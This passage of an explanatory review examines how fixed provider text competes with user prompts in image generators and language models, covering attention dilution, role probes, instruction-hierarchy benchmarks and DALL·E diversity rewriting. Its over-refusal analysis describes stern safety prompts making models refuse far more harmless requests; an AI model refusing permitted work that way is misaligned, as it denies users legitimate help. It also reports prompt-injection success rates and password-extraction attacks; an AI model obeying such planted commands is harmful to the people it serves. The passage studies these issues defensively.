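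This loss matters only if the image model uses the padding. *Padding Tone* found that Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL barely use it. The padding carried meaning in two other models, whose developers had trained all or part of the text encoder for image generation. The study didn't include Stable Diffusion 1.4, for which Yuan and colleagues developed PromptGuard. That model also uses a frozen CLIP encoder, so its padding probably matters little, but this is an inference.

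Some newer versions of CLIP accept longer text, and the end of a prompt may have less influence in them. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that the end marker in one such version, Long-CLIP, attends less strongly to later tokens. A safety control placed after a long description could therefore have less effect, but the measurement covers only attention in the last layer, not the generated images.

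### Encoders that read in both directions

T5, the text encoder in DeepFloyd IF and one of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, has no causal restriction. Every token can attend to every other, so neither equation holds. A prefix's vectors can change with the request, and an appended control can change the vector for "firefighter" itself. Order does not limit which tokens can influence each other, but it still matters because the encoder takes the distance between tokens into account.

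*DiT-Air* (2025) compared a causal and a bidirectional version of the same CLIP model. The two were about equally good at classifying and retrieving images, but an image generator produced better images that matched the prompt more closely when it used the bidirectional version as its text encoder. The versions also summarised text differently during training (the causal one used the last token, the bidirectional one an average over all tokens), so attention direction may not be the only cause.

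PromptGuard worked much less well on DeepFloyd IF, which has a bidirectional text encoder, than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two models differ in many other ways, but a bidirectional encoder was clearly not enough to make the safety control work better.

A prefix's tokens may also pick up information from the user's request later, inside the image model. The text vectors stay fixed while the picture forms in Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, but in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, text and image tokens attend to each other and both change. *Padding Tone* found that padding in FLUX starts out nearly empty but picks up visual information during denoising. When only the padding kept its information, the pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the originals, compared with 0.46 for an empty prompt. The provider's tokens presumably can pick up information this way too, but only if they reach the image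 model. This would not help in a system like the one tested for *i1*, where the developers discarded the prefix's vectors after encoding.

### Dilution

Attention weights add up to one, so more user text leaves less for the prefix. If each of $k$ prefix tokens has score $a$ and each of $n$ user tokens has score $b$, the prefix receives

$$\frac{k\,e^{a}}{k\,e^{a} + n\,e^{b}}$$

of the attention. The table shows this share for five prefix tokens. Seventy user tokens are the most that fit beside them in CLIP, and 295 would fill the default limit of 300 in Hugging Face's program for SANA.

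| User tokens | Equal scores | Prefix one point higher | User's text one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.0% | 40.5% | 8.4% |
| 70 | 6.7% | 16.3% | 2.6% |
| 295 | 1.7% | 4.4% | 0.6% |

Only the ratio $k/n$ and the difference $a - b$ matter. In the form of odds,

$$\ln\frac{\text{prefix's share}}{\text{user's share}} = \ln\frac{k}{n} + (a - b).$$

If the user's text grows from 20 tokens to 70, the prefix needs a score $\ln 3.5$, or about 1.25 points, higher to keep its 20% of the attention. The score it needs rises only with the logarithm of the text's length, but rises by a full point for every point added to the text's own score. A few words that match the image model's queries well can therefore take more attention from the prefix than a long description that matches them weakly.

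Inside a causal encoder, the prefix's share of attention also depends on a token's position in the request. The first user token after a five-token prefix attends only to the prefix and itself, so if all attention scores are equal, the prefix receives 83% of its attention. The prefix's share falls to 20% for the 20th user token and 6.7% for the 70th. A prefix should therefore affect the start of a request more strongly than its end.

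### What the single-layer picture leaves out

Stable Diffusion always passes 77 vectors to the image model, including the markers and the padding. If all 77 had equal scores, five prefix tokens would get 6.5% of each image patch's attention, however much the user wrote. The formula works better if the padding gets little attention, which *Padding Tone* observed in SDXL.

Assuming equal scores is an even bigger simplification. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Training raised the median gap from about two points to 17–18 points in the early layers and more in the deep ones. A token that scores 17 points higher than another gets more than 20 million times its weight. A trained attention head can therefore give five prefix tokens nearly all of its attention, or almost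 none, whatever the length of the user's text.

The formula also describes only one layer, but a model has many. In the first layer, the word "firefighter" picks up some information from the prefix. In the second, a later word attends to "firefighter" and picks up some of that information. Through this route, which Xiang calls relay, the prefix can influence tokens that hardly attend to it directly.

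Xiang measured what remains of a prompt by giving a model two different prompts followed by the same text and comparing the model's internal vectors along that text. Any difference between the vectors must come from the prompts. This difference shrank roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. Pure dilution would give $\alpha = 1$, so ten times as much text would leave a tenth of the difference. In the deeper layers of trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7, so ten times as much text would leave 20% to 28%. The difference faded even more slowly in untrained models, where relay accounted for most of what remained. It faded about as fast when the prompts were two unrelated sentences as when they differed by one word.

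Attention weights were a poor guide to these results. In trained models, a few tokens, often the first one, attract a lot of attention without carrying information specific to the prompt. A provider therefore can't conclude from strong attention to the start of the prefix that the prefix has much effect.

A single independent researcher made these measurements on language models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The measurements show how long a trace of the prompt lasts, not whether the model obeys it.

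### Distance in a conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, followed one attention head of LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote an answer, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention fell smoothly with distance, the share would have declined steadily whoever wrote the text. In this head, at least, the model's own words seem to have diluted the system prompt less than its partner's did. In Xiang's preliminary test, however, the trace of the prompt faded at about the same rate through human text and the model's own. The findings can both be right, because Xiang measured the vectors and Li and colleagues measured the attention weights.

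Li and colleagues also had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts. Over eight rounds, the copy under test followed its own instructions less and less, and gradually began to follow its partner's. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later studies in which compliance also declined as conversations grew longer. An image service that rewrites requests with a language model could have the same problem if the rewriter reads the whole conversation, because its instructions would be farther from the latest request with each turn.

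### Whether the model treats the text as a system instruction

Tags around a language model's system prompt mark it as coming from the provider or developer. The instruction hierarchy relies on the model recognising the role of each piece of text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models do this.

In ordinary conversations, text inside user tags usually sounds like a user, so a classifier trained on conversations could learn the style and ignore the tags. Ye and colleagues therefore placed the same neutral passages from the web inside the tags for each of five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, and output from a tool. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to identify the role from the model's internal vectors. Because the passages were identical, the probe could tell the roles apart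 only by the effect of the tags. For each token, the probe gives a probability for every role, and they call the probability for the system role "Systemness".

The probes also worked on real conversations, although they were not trained on any. The results showed that style can override the tags. In four models, text written by real users kept an average "user" probability of 76% to 88% even when the researchers tagged it as tool output. The probe readings also predicted which injections would succeed. In 1,000 trials in which a web page contained a planted command, the success rate rose from 2% for commands with the lowest "user" readings to 70% for those with the highest.

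For the system role, position mattered most. Ye and colleagues removed all tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and ran them through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Text at the very beginning had a Systemness close to 100%, and Systemness fell almost steadily with position. They then inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. Its Systemness was about 5%, similar to that of the untagged text just before it. Even when the system prompt came first, Systemness dropped quickly as the text went on.

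This suggests that the later parts of a long system prompt may have less authority, so a provider might do well to put its safety rules in the opening sentences. The evidence is still thin. Ye and colleagues ran the position test on only one model and point out that developers train models on system prompts in very different ways. The model may also have seen few system messages mid-conversation during training, so the low reading may partly reflect an unfamiliar layout.

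They also tested whether the readings predict the model's behavior. They gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system and the user made incompatible requests, and used the ratio of system to user readings, taken before the model answered, to predict whether it would follow the user. The AUC was 0.74, which means that given one random case where the model followed the user and one where it followed the system, the ratio ranks them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of tokens alone gave an AUC of 0.59. Role readings therefore carry information that length doesn't, but a provider who relied on them would still misjudge many cases. With only 160 prompts, the AUC is uncertain by several points.

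None of this applies to a plain CLIP encoder, which has no roles. It could matter for prompt rewriting and for models like Qwen-Image that encode the request with a language model and a system prompt.

### How the user changes the prefix's relative place

The user can't move the prefix but controls how much text follows it and in what order. A long description lowers the prefix's share of attention and puts more text between the prefix and the end of the prompt. In a chat, every new message adds to that distance. In a causal encoder, words at the end of the request also attend less to the prefix than words at the beginning do.

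An honest user can dilute the prefix just by writing a detailed prompt. A five-token prefix makes up a fifth of the combined text when the request is 20 tokens long, but only a fifteenth when the user spends 70 tokens describing a 1910 fire crew down to the buttons on their coats. CLIP's length limit keeps the dilution from going much further. Newer encoders that accept hundreds of tokens remove this accidental protection unless the provider lengthens its text too.

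A control appended to the user's text stays next to the end of the input however much the user writes. More user text still dilutes its influence, and in a causal encoder the control can't affect the representations of the user's tokens, because they come before it.

### Repeating the provider's text at the end

A provider can combine both positions by sending $[p; x; p]$. The first copy can influence every user token, and the second can attend to the whole request. Repetition also doubles $k$. If all attention scores are equal, a five-token text's share of attention rises from 20% to 33% beside 20 user tokens, and from 7.1% to 13.3% beside 65, the most that CLIP can fit with both copies.

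Li and colleagues tested a related method on LLaMA2-chat-70B, repeating the system prompt before the user's turns instead of at the end. The model followed its instructions more consistently, especially late in the conversation, but more repetition also lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The copies also took up much of the context window. In an image encoder with room for 75 tokens, including a 20-token control twice would leave 35 for the user.

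A second copy may also carry less authority than the first. If other models resemble gpt-oss-20b, a system tag near the end of the input does little to make the text count as a system instruction, so the copy would have to work by being close to the answer. That can be enough against careless attackers. Restating the user's task after untrusted data stopped many hand-written injections, but Nasr and colleagues broke this defence with adaptive attacks. A learned text may not work at the end of the input, since Llama 3.1 gave poor answers when Chen and colleagues trained their DefensiveTokens for that position.

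Anyone who runs the model can instead raise the prefix's score $a$ without adding tokens. Xiang did this by adding $s \ln((k+n)/k)$ to the scores of the prompt's tokens, where $s$ sets the strength, so the boost grows with the length of the text that follows. In the single-layer formula with otherwise equal scores, $s = 0.5$ would give five prefix tokens 36% of the attention when 20 user tokens follow and 22% when 70 follow.

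At that strength, a small Qwen model obeyed an instruction to write only in French 94% of the time, up from 31%. A larger version's rate rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. A constant boost of the same average size worked just as well on the larger model, so the extra attention helped whether or not it grew with length. But the larger model also wrote about the instruction itself more often. It did so in the second half of 56% to 69% of its outputs, up from 19%, although the test forced it to keep writing after its story had ended. An image model might similarly draw the provider's words into the picture if its operator gave them too much weight.

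## Outweighing the prefix with ordinary instructions

Suppose the provider uses the prefix to request people of varied ages and genders, and a user types "a firefighter, a man of about sixty with a grey beard". The user's description conflicts with the prefix, even though the user isn't attacking anything and may not know the prefix exists.

An image model with a plain CLIP encoder gives priority to neither the provider's prefix nor the user's prompt, so the outcome depends on which one matches the unfinished picture better. The user's "grey beard" should usually outweigh the prefix's "varied", because it names something to draw in a particular place, while "varied" describes a set of pictures and nothing visible in any one of them. This is an inference from how attention works, not a measured result.

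A language model can learn the instruction hierarchy only as a tendency. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that people often compare system prompts to privileged commands in a computer, although nobody directly programs system prompts to take precedence. An ordinary request can therefore outweigh the provider's prompt in a language model too.

### How often models drop a guardrail

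To measure this, Mu and colleagues collected system prompts from assistants people had published in OpenAI's GPT Store and on Hugging Face's HuggingChat. They edited 14 of them for testing and added a rule to stay on task. In one of the 14, the model is a sales email writer that must not engage with other topics. In one test, a user who can't work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription asks for a cold email to Tim Cook. GPT-4o kept to the rule and offered to help with sales emails, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email to Cook.

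The researchers wrote 239 such cases by hand. Some fit the system prompt and others conflict with it, but none uses encoded text or other tricks aimed at language models. GPT-4o judged whether each response kept all the guardrails, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample. GPT-4o itself failed 35% of the cases, Llama 3.1 8B failed 53%, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, failed 17%. These rates are uncertain by five or six percentage points. They also include failures unrelated to the user's wishes, since about half the cases add a list of banned words, which models had trouble avoiding.

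Models can follow an instruction less reliably in the system prompt than in the user's message, even when nothing contradicts it. In another test, Mu and colleagues moved simple requirements, such as including at least 12 placeholders in a CV, from the user's message to the system prompt. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 84.3% to 78.1% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 77.9% to 66.6%. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well in both positions.

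Models also have trouble following every guardrail in a system prompt that contains many of them. The real prompts in the study contained 5.1 guardrails on average. As Mu and colleagues increased the number to 20 in the prompt for a text adventure game, the share of games in which a model applied all of them fell towards zero for every model they tested. The models may still have applied most of the guardrails, since a model that applied each one 80% of the time, independently, would apply all 20 in only about 1% of games. But a provider that adds a guardrail after every embarrassing incident may end up with a prompt that the model rarely follows in full.

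Of these language models, DeepSeek's R1 is the most similar to an image model with a prefix, because its published template puts the system prompt at the front of the conversation with no marker to identify it. R1 passed 46.9% of the handwritten cases, about the same as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Mu and colleagues take the template as a sign that system prompts were not a priority for DeepSeek, so the missing marker may only partly explain R1's score.

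### What training can add

For training, Mu and colleagues used 1,850 other system prompts from the same two sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five conflicting and five compatible user messages for each prompt, and GPT-4o answered them. The researchers fine-tuned models on these answers and other chat data. They also used preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same request and raises the probability of the better one. Many of the worse answers came from a small model that often ignored its system prompt.

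The table shows pass rates as percentages. The distractor test fills the conversation with examples of an unrelated task before checking whether the model still follows its system prompt. The rules test includes cases such as keeping a secret from unauthorised users. The password game uses attacks that human players wrote to make a model reveal a password or accept a wrong one. It also checks that the model accepts the correct password.

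| Model | Handwritten cases | Distractors | Rules | Password game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 | 55.5 |
| With good answers only | 50.6 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 77.1 |
| With preference pairs only | 72.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 46.9 |
| With both | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.4 | 48.2 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| o3-mini | 83.3 | 81.5 | 93.5 | 84.7 |

Training Llama on good answers alone made it much better at enforcing rules against a hostile user, but more than halved its score on distractors. Training it on preference pairs alone had almost the opposite effect. A provider that tested only one kind of conflict could easily pick a training method that makes the model worse at handling another.

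With both, the small Llama model did better on all four tests than GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to follow the instruction hierarchy. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by two points. It passed 66.9% of the handwritten cases and failed the other third. GPT-4o scored a similar 65.3%, which makes sense because the Llama model was trained on GPT-4o's answers.

### Amplifying the system prompt

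Mu and colleagues also strengthened the system prompt without any training, using classifier-free guidance, the method that Stable Diffusion uses to exaggerate a prompt's influence. At each step, the language model calculates the probability of every possible next token $w$ twice, once with the provider's text $p$ and once without it. The user's text $x$ and the answer so far are present both times. The program then samples from

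$$\log \hat{P}(w) = \log P(w \mid x) + \gamma\,\big[\log P(w \mid p, x) - \log P(w \mid x)\big].$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary generation with the system prompt, and larger values amplify whatever difference the system prompt makes.

Suppose only two first words are possible, "Sorry" and "Here", and the system prompt raises the probability of "Sorry" from 10% to 40% and lowers that of "Here" from 90% to 60%. The formula is equivalent to giving each word a score of $P(w \mid p, x)^\gamma / P(w \mid x)^{\gamma-1}$, so with $\gamma = 2$ "Sorry" gets $0.4^2/0.1 = 1.6$ and "Here" gets $0.6^2/0.9 = 0.4$. After rescaling the scores to sum to 1, the model starts with "Sorry" 80% of the time instead of 40%. Guidance would have no effect if the system prompt did not change the probabilities.

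Dividing by a very small probability can give an absurd word a high score. Mu and colleagues therefore excluded any word whose probability with the system prompt present was less than a tenth of the most likely word's.

Guidance helped Llama 3.1 8B most with distractors, where its pass rate rose from 63.3% to 78.8%. The rate rose from 51.9% to 57.7% on the handwritten cases and from 55.4% to 61.0% in the password game. (The starting values come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from the table's.) Each result uses the best of a range of values for $\gamma$, and the best value differed between tests, so a provider that has to choose one value in advance should expect somewhat smaller gains. On the version of Llama given both kinds of training, guidance raised the handwritten score by less than two points. Giving the system prompt extra attention, another method that needs no training,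 brought little improvement in any setting that Mu and colleagues tried.

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) uses a run with the model's default system prompt in place of the run with no system prompt. The aim is to cancel the habits of a helpful assistant, which can work against unusual instructions. The paper reports gains of up to 45 percentage points in refusing off-topic requests and up to 8.5 points in following precise instructions.

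Stable Diffusion compares the noise prediction for the full prompt with the one for an empty prompt, so it amplifies the provider's words and the user's together. To amplify only what the prefix adds, an image provider could instead compare the prediction for $[p; x]$ with the one for $x$ alone. But if the prefix barely changes the prediction, there would still be little to amplify, and a higher $\gamma$ would also exaggerate any unwanted side effects.

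### Stronger wording, persistent users and larger models

Later studies confirm that training on the hierarchy has not settled these conflicts. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, reports that models resolve conflicts with only moderate accuracy and sometimes follow the lower-ranked instruction more reliably. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B by default follows the user when the system prompt and the user disagree about the output format. A simple classifier identified which instruction the model was following from its internal vectors, with 97% balanced accuracy. In the paper's example, adding a suitable vector to the model's internal state made it switch to the system prompt's format.

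A provider may hope that firmer wording will help. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests rules at three levels of strictness. The first states the rule plainly, the second adds strengthening clauses and an order to ignore attempts to override it, and the third also prescribes a refusal. Some user requests ask for the forbidden thing directly. Others lead to it indirectly, such as by asking for "a couple of examples" when the system prompt forbids the word "example". Indirect requests are how honest users run into a rule they don't know about.

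Across 32 model configurations, models followed the system prompt's rule over the user's conflicting request in 84.6% of cases on average. When conflicts with tool output are included, scores range from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. Stricter wording helped some models, but the benefit depended on the model and on how the conflicting instruction reached it. At the strictest level, a model also had to give the prescribed refusal to pass, so a lower score there doesn't necessarily mean that the user got what the rule forbade. The researchers work at HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security.

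Users can also word their instructions more firmly. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of system and user instructions for two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models did worst when a strongly worded user instruction conflicted with a weakly worded system prompt. Repeating the conflicting request also helped the user. When it appeared in two turns instead of one, most of the untrained models kept the system's rule less than 15% of the time. Firmer system wording helped them recover after a single conflict but wasn't enough after a repeated one.

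These conflicts were mostly harmless, such as a system prompt that requires structured data and a user who wants plain text, but they could make a model fail its task. When asked to name the language of a text, the two models scored 95.8 and 100.0 out of 100 with no other instruction. Adding a contradictory, lower-ranked instruction cut their scores to 4.5 and 0.6. Preference training on conflicts raised the scores to 70.7 for Qwen and 15.2 for Llama, but it also cut Llama's score from 95.4 to 47.9 when the additional instructions agreed with the task.

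Larger models do not always handle conflicting instructions better. On the handwritten cases by Mu and colleagues, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 passed more often than the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, at 47.3% against 37.7%. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, found the reverse for a different kind of conflict. They gave models a task, such as translating a text, and hid three stray instructions in the text, such as an editor's note asking for another format. A model passed only if it did the task and ignored all three instructions. Among Qwen3 models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion).

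Reasoning before answering worsened the results of the small and medium Qwen models with a conventional architecture, but improved those of the three that use a mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each token. The leading commercial models generally did better, though none was fully robust.

Su and colleagues explain the decline by comparing each model's perplexity on correct and distracted answers. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. The distracted answers had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones for the smallest model, but only 1.30 times for the 32-billion-parameter model. However, the distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model. The larger models may assign them higher probability partly because they produce similar text, so the drop in the ratio probably overstates how much size affects a model's ability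 to distinguish correct answers from distracted ones.

The study shows that a model that understands instructions better can do worse when it has to decide which ones to follow. It doesn't show that a larger model is more likely to let a user override the system prompt, because the stray instructions were in reference material the user supplied, not in the user's own request. Training can correct some of this problem. With reinforcement learning, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task came from the system prompt.

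### Refusing more and judging better

When a safety prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, there are two possible reasons. The model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

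$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(50\%) = 0$, $z(80\%) = 0.84$ and $z(10\%) = -1.28$. Discriminability, $d'$, is higher when refusals track harm more closely, and the criterion, $c$, is lower when the model refuses more readily.

The table gives an invented example. The first row shows the refusal rates before a provider adds a stern safety prompt, the second shows the rates afterward, and the third shows the rates the provider presumably wanted.

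| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| With the stern prompt | 95% | 35% | 2.03 | −0.63 |
| With better judgement | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |

The stern prompt makes the model more likely to refuse but barely changes how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the model refuses 15 more harmful requests and 2,475 more harmless ones out of every 10,000. The second and third rows would look identical in a report that covered only harmful requests.

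In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) looked for this pattern in 13 language models. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or offering a safe alternative. The prompts also had three levels of clarity: vague, explicit, and explicit with instructions for uncertain cases. Ten open models answered the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

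Prompt family accounted for 29% of the variation in $c$ left unexplained by the other factors, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in $d'$. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that prioritised refusal (average $c$ of 0.30) than under those that prioritised answering (0.55). Clearer prompts lowered $c$ from 0.51 to 0.36, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. $d'$ varied far more with the choice of model, from 0.98 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

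The shifts in $c$ translate into refusal rates through $z(H) = d'/2 - c$ and $z(F) = -d'/2 - c$. A model with a $d'$ of 2.4 would refuse about 74% of harmful and 4% of harmless requests at the higher criterion, and about 82% and 7% at the lower one. For some providers, refusing more harmful requests may well be worth refusing more harmless ones too.

The comparison between models is less certain than the effect of the prompts. Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on only 28 to 30 requests each. When they restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the values of $d'$ changed, but prompt family still affected $c$ more than $d'$. The labelling is another weakness. A small language model sorted the responses into refusals and other types, and the final labels matched a human rater's on only 69% of the 105 responses checked.

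When a request is harmful, the binary analysis also counts a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse, although either may be the best response. The prompt families written to encourage clarification raised its share of responses from 32.3% to 47.4%, and the safe-help family raised the share of safe alternatives from 2.8% to 6.8%. A system prompt can therefore improve responses in a way that $d'$ does not measure, by leading the model to respond with something more useful than a refusal.

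PromptGuard never refuses, so the analysis doesn't carry over directly. One could define $H$ as the share of harmful requests whose harmful content the control removes, and $F$ as the share of harmless requests whose pictures it spoils. The published figures don't give $F$, because an average CLIP score doesn't show how many pictures were spoiled. But strengthening the political vector reduced both the unsafe ratio and the match with harmless captions, as a shift in criterion would.

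### When the user should win

The benchmarks above assume the system prompt should take priority and count a failure when the model follows a conflicting user instruction. This scoring is correct for safety rules. If the provider forbids gore, even a detailed and insistent request for it gives no reason for an exception. There can be good reasons, such as illustrating a first-aid manual, but the provider has to decide which ones to accept, because anyone can claim to be writing a manual.

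A diversity prefix, by contrast, exists because a prompt like "a firefighter" leaves the person's age and sex open, and the model would otherwise fill them in with a stereotype. A user who writes "a man of about sixty" has already specified both. That user is describing a picture, not attacking a safeguard, so the prefix should yield. It should probably also yield when the request implies these details, as with the crew of a particular fire station in 1910. Park and colleagues built this distinction into FairPro.

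A request that names someone's sex or ethnicity can still be illegitimate. For example, a user may name an ethnic group to get a hateful caricature. The safety rule should block the caricature, since randomly changing the person's ethnicity wouldn't fix it.

A strict ranking of instructions gets the diversity case wrong. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Yang and colleagues weight each instruction by rank and use a solver to find the set without contradictions that has the greatest total weight. If a system instruction weighs 100 and a user instruction 10, "vary the gender" outweighs "a male firefighter", and the solver discards the user's request. The method works as designed, but the provider has written a default as a command. Changing the system instruction to "Vary the gender unless the user specifies it" would remove the contradiction.

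A language model that rewrites prompts can interpret such a condition, though it may misjudge what counts as specified. A CLIP encoder can't be expected to apply it, because "unless" becomes another vector in the description and nothing labels the user's words as coming from "the user".

### Why one fixed text serves both aims badly

Without conditions, a provider can adjust only how strongly the prefix affects a plain image model. Suppose again that a diversity prefix adds a constant to the log-odds that a picture shows a woman, and that a safety prefix subtracts a constant from the log-odds of gore. The table shows the resulting probabilities for a weak prefix, which shifts the log-odds by 2, and a strong one, which shifts them by 10.

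| Request and feature | No prefix | Weak prefix | Strong prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A firefighter": shows a woman | 5% | 27% | 99.9% |
| "A male firefighter": shows a woman | 0.03% | 0.2% | 88% |
| "A car crash": shows gore | 50% | 12% | 0.005% |
| An explicit request for gore: shows gore | 99.8% | 98% | 2% |

The weak prefix does roughly what a diversity prefix should. It makes women more common when the request doesn't specify a gender and has almost no effect when the user asks for a man. It fails as a safety prefix because users who explicitly ask for gore still get it. The strong prefix blocks those explicit requests, but a diversity prefix that strong would produce women in most cases where users ask for men.

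The provider could try to give each aim its own strength, for example by training separate vectors, as Yuan and colleagues did for PromptGuard's four categories. This would be better than using one strength for everything, but many ways of reinforcing a prefix act on the whole text. Repeating it, increasing the attention it gets or applying guidance with a higher $\gamma$ strengthens the diversity part along with the safety part. Ranking the system prompt above the user has a similar effect in a language model, because a default about gender then has the same authority as a ban on gore unless the wording separates them.

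Setting the strengths separately would also leave each part with the problem that Gupta and Tanwisuth describe. A stronger safety text removes more gore for users who are trying to get it, but also more blood from the first-aid manual. A stronger diversity text changes more of the open requests, but also more of the specified ones. Moving the criterion doesn't fix these mistakes, because they come from treating different requests alike.

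To find those mistakes, a provider needs to test each part of the prefix on two sets of requests. For the diversity part, one set would leave age and sex open and the other would state them, and the prefix should change nothing in the second. For the safety part, one set would contain explicit requests for forbidden material and the other would contain harmless requests that use similar words. An average over all four sets would be useless, because a user's request overriding the prefix is a success in some sets and a failure in others.

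## Fixed prompt controls in deployed image generators

Researchers mostly tested the learned controls described so far in isolation, on open models. A commercial service combines the provider's words with refusals, filters and sometimes a second model, and outsiders see little more than the pictures. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 are among the better-documented cases. In both, OpenAI applied a fixed rule for changing prompts, and the words that reached the image model varied. The available evidence doesn't suggest that OpenAI put the same text before every request in either system.

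### The words on the signs

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for making DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse. OpenAI wrote that the technique was applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

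The twelvefold increase is hard to interpret without the starting share, because it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. If OpenAI compared shares of users, at most one user in twelve can have seen diversity before the change, so the old pictures must have looked very uniform. But the evaluation recorded users' impressions, which may differ from a count of the people in the pictures.

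The announcement didn't explain how the technique worked, but users soon found a clue. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a person holding a sign and ended the request just before the sign's text. DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman with a sign that read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE", as New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported. In *A Sign That Spells*, Offert and Phan (2022) credit the discovery to Andy Baio, who posted a similar experiment on Twitter on the day of the announcement. Both accounts can be true, since many people shared such pictures that week.

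The generated signs suggest that OpenAI added its words after the user's text. If a request ends with "a sign that says" and the provider adds "black", the combined prompt describes a sign with that word on it. At the front of the prompt, the word would more naturally have described the person than the lettering. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that image models of the time rarely produced coherent text that wasn't in the prompt, so coincidence is unlikely.

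An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed part of this, telling New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and a gender, with weights based on the world's population. The position of the added words is still the users' inference. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't explain how the system recognised an underspecified prompt, and it declined to give New Scientist access to test the system.

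If the users were right, the control appended words that changed from request to request. Randomly chosen words can differ from picture to picture, unlike a fixed instruction to "vary gender", but they don't guarantee a mixed set. If the system chose men or women with equal probability, independently for each of four pictures, one set in eight would still show only men or only women.

Users couldn't see the modified prompt, and the announcement described no way to turn the technique off. The rule didn't apply if users stated a race or gender, which is appropriate for a diversity default. It was less sensible for the rule to count stick figures as people, since they don't need a specified race.

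Offert and Phan criticize OpenAI for adding hidden words to users' prompts instead of fixing the model. They acknowledge that the pictures visibly improved after the change, but object that the words only covered up the model's bias toward white people. Any control that leaves the weights unchanged has this limitation. Offert and Phan also claim that the technique failed, but that doesn't follow, because its stated aim was more varied pictures.

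### Rewriting for DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used ChatGPT to rewrite each request. In an early trial, people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to make the rewritten prompts describe more diverse people. According to OpenAI, the system did this only when the request didn't specify such details.

OpenAI scored several versions of its prompt rewriting on tasks that represented the behaviour it wanted. It also tested a second rewriting step, in which another language model revised ChatGPT's prompt. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

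| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Improved for diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Better fixed instructions added 3.2 points, while a second rewrite added between 10.3 and 13.1. OpenAI launched with the improved instructions alone to limit delay and complexity, although they had the second-lowest score of the six configurations and it knew of a considerably better one. The test assessed the prompts, not the images, so it couldn't detect when the image model didn't follow the prompt.

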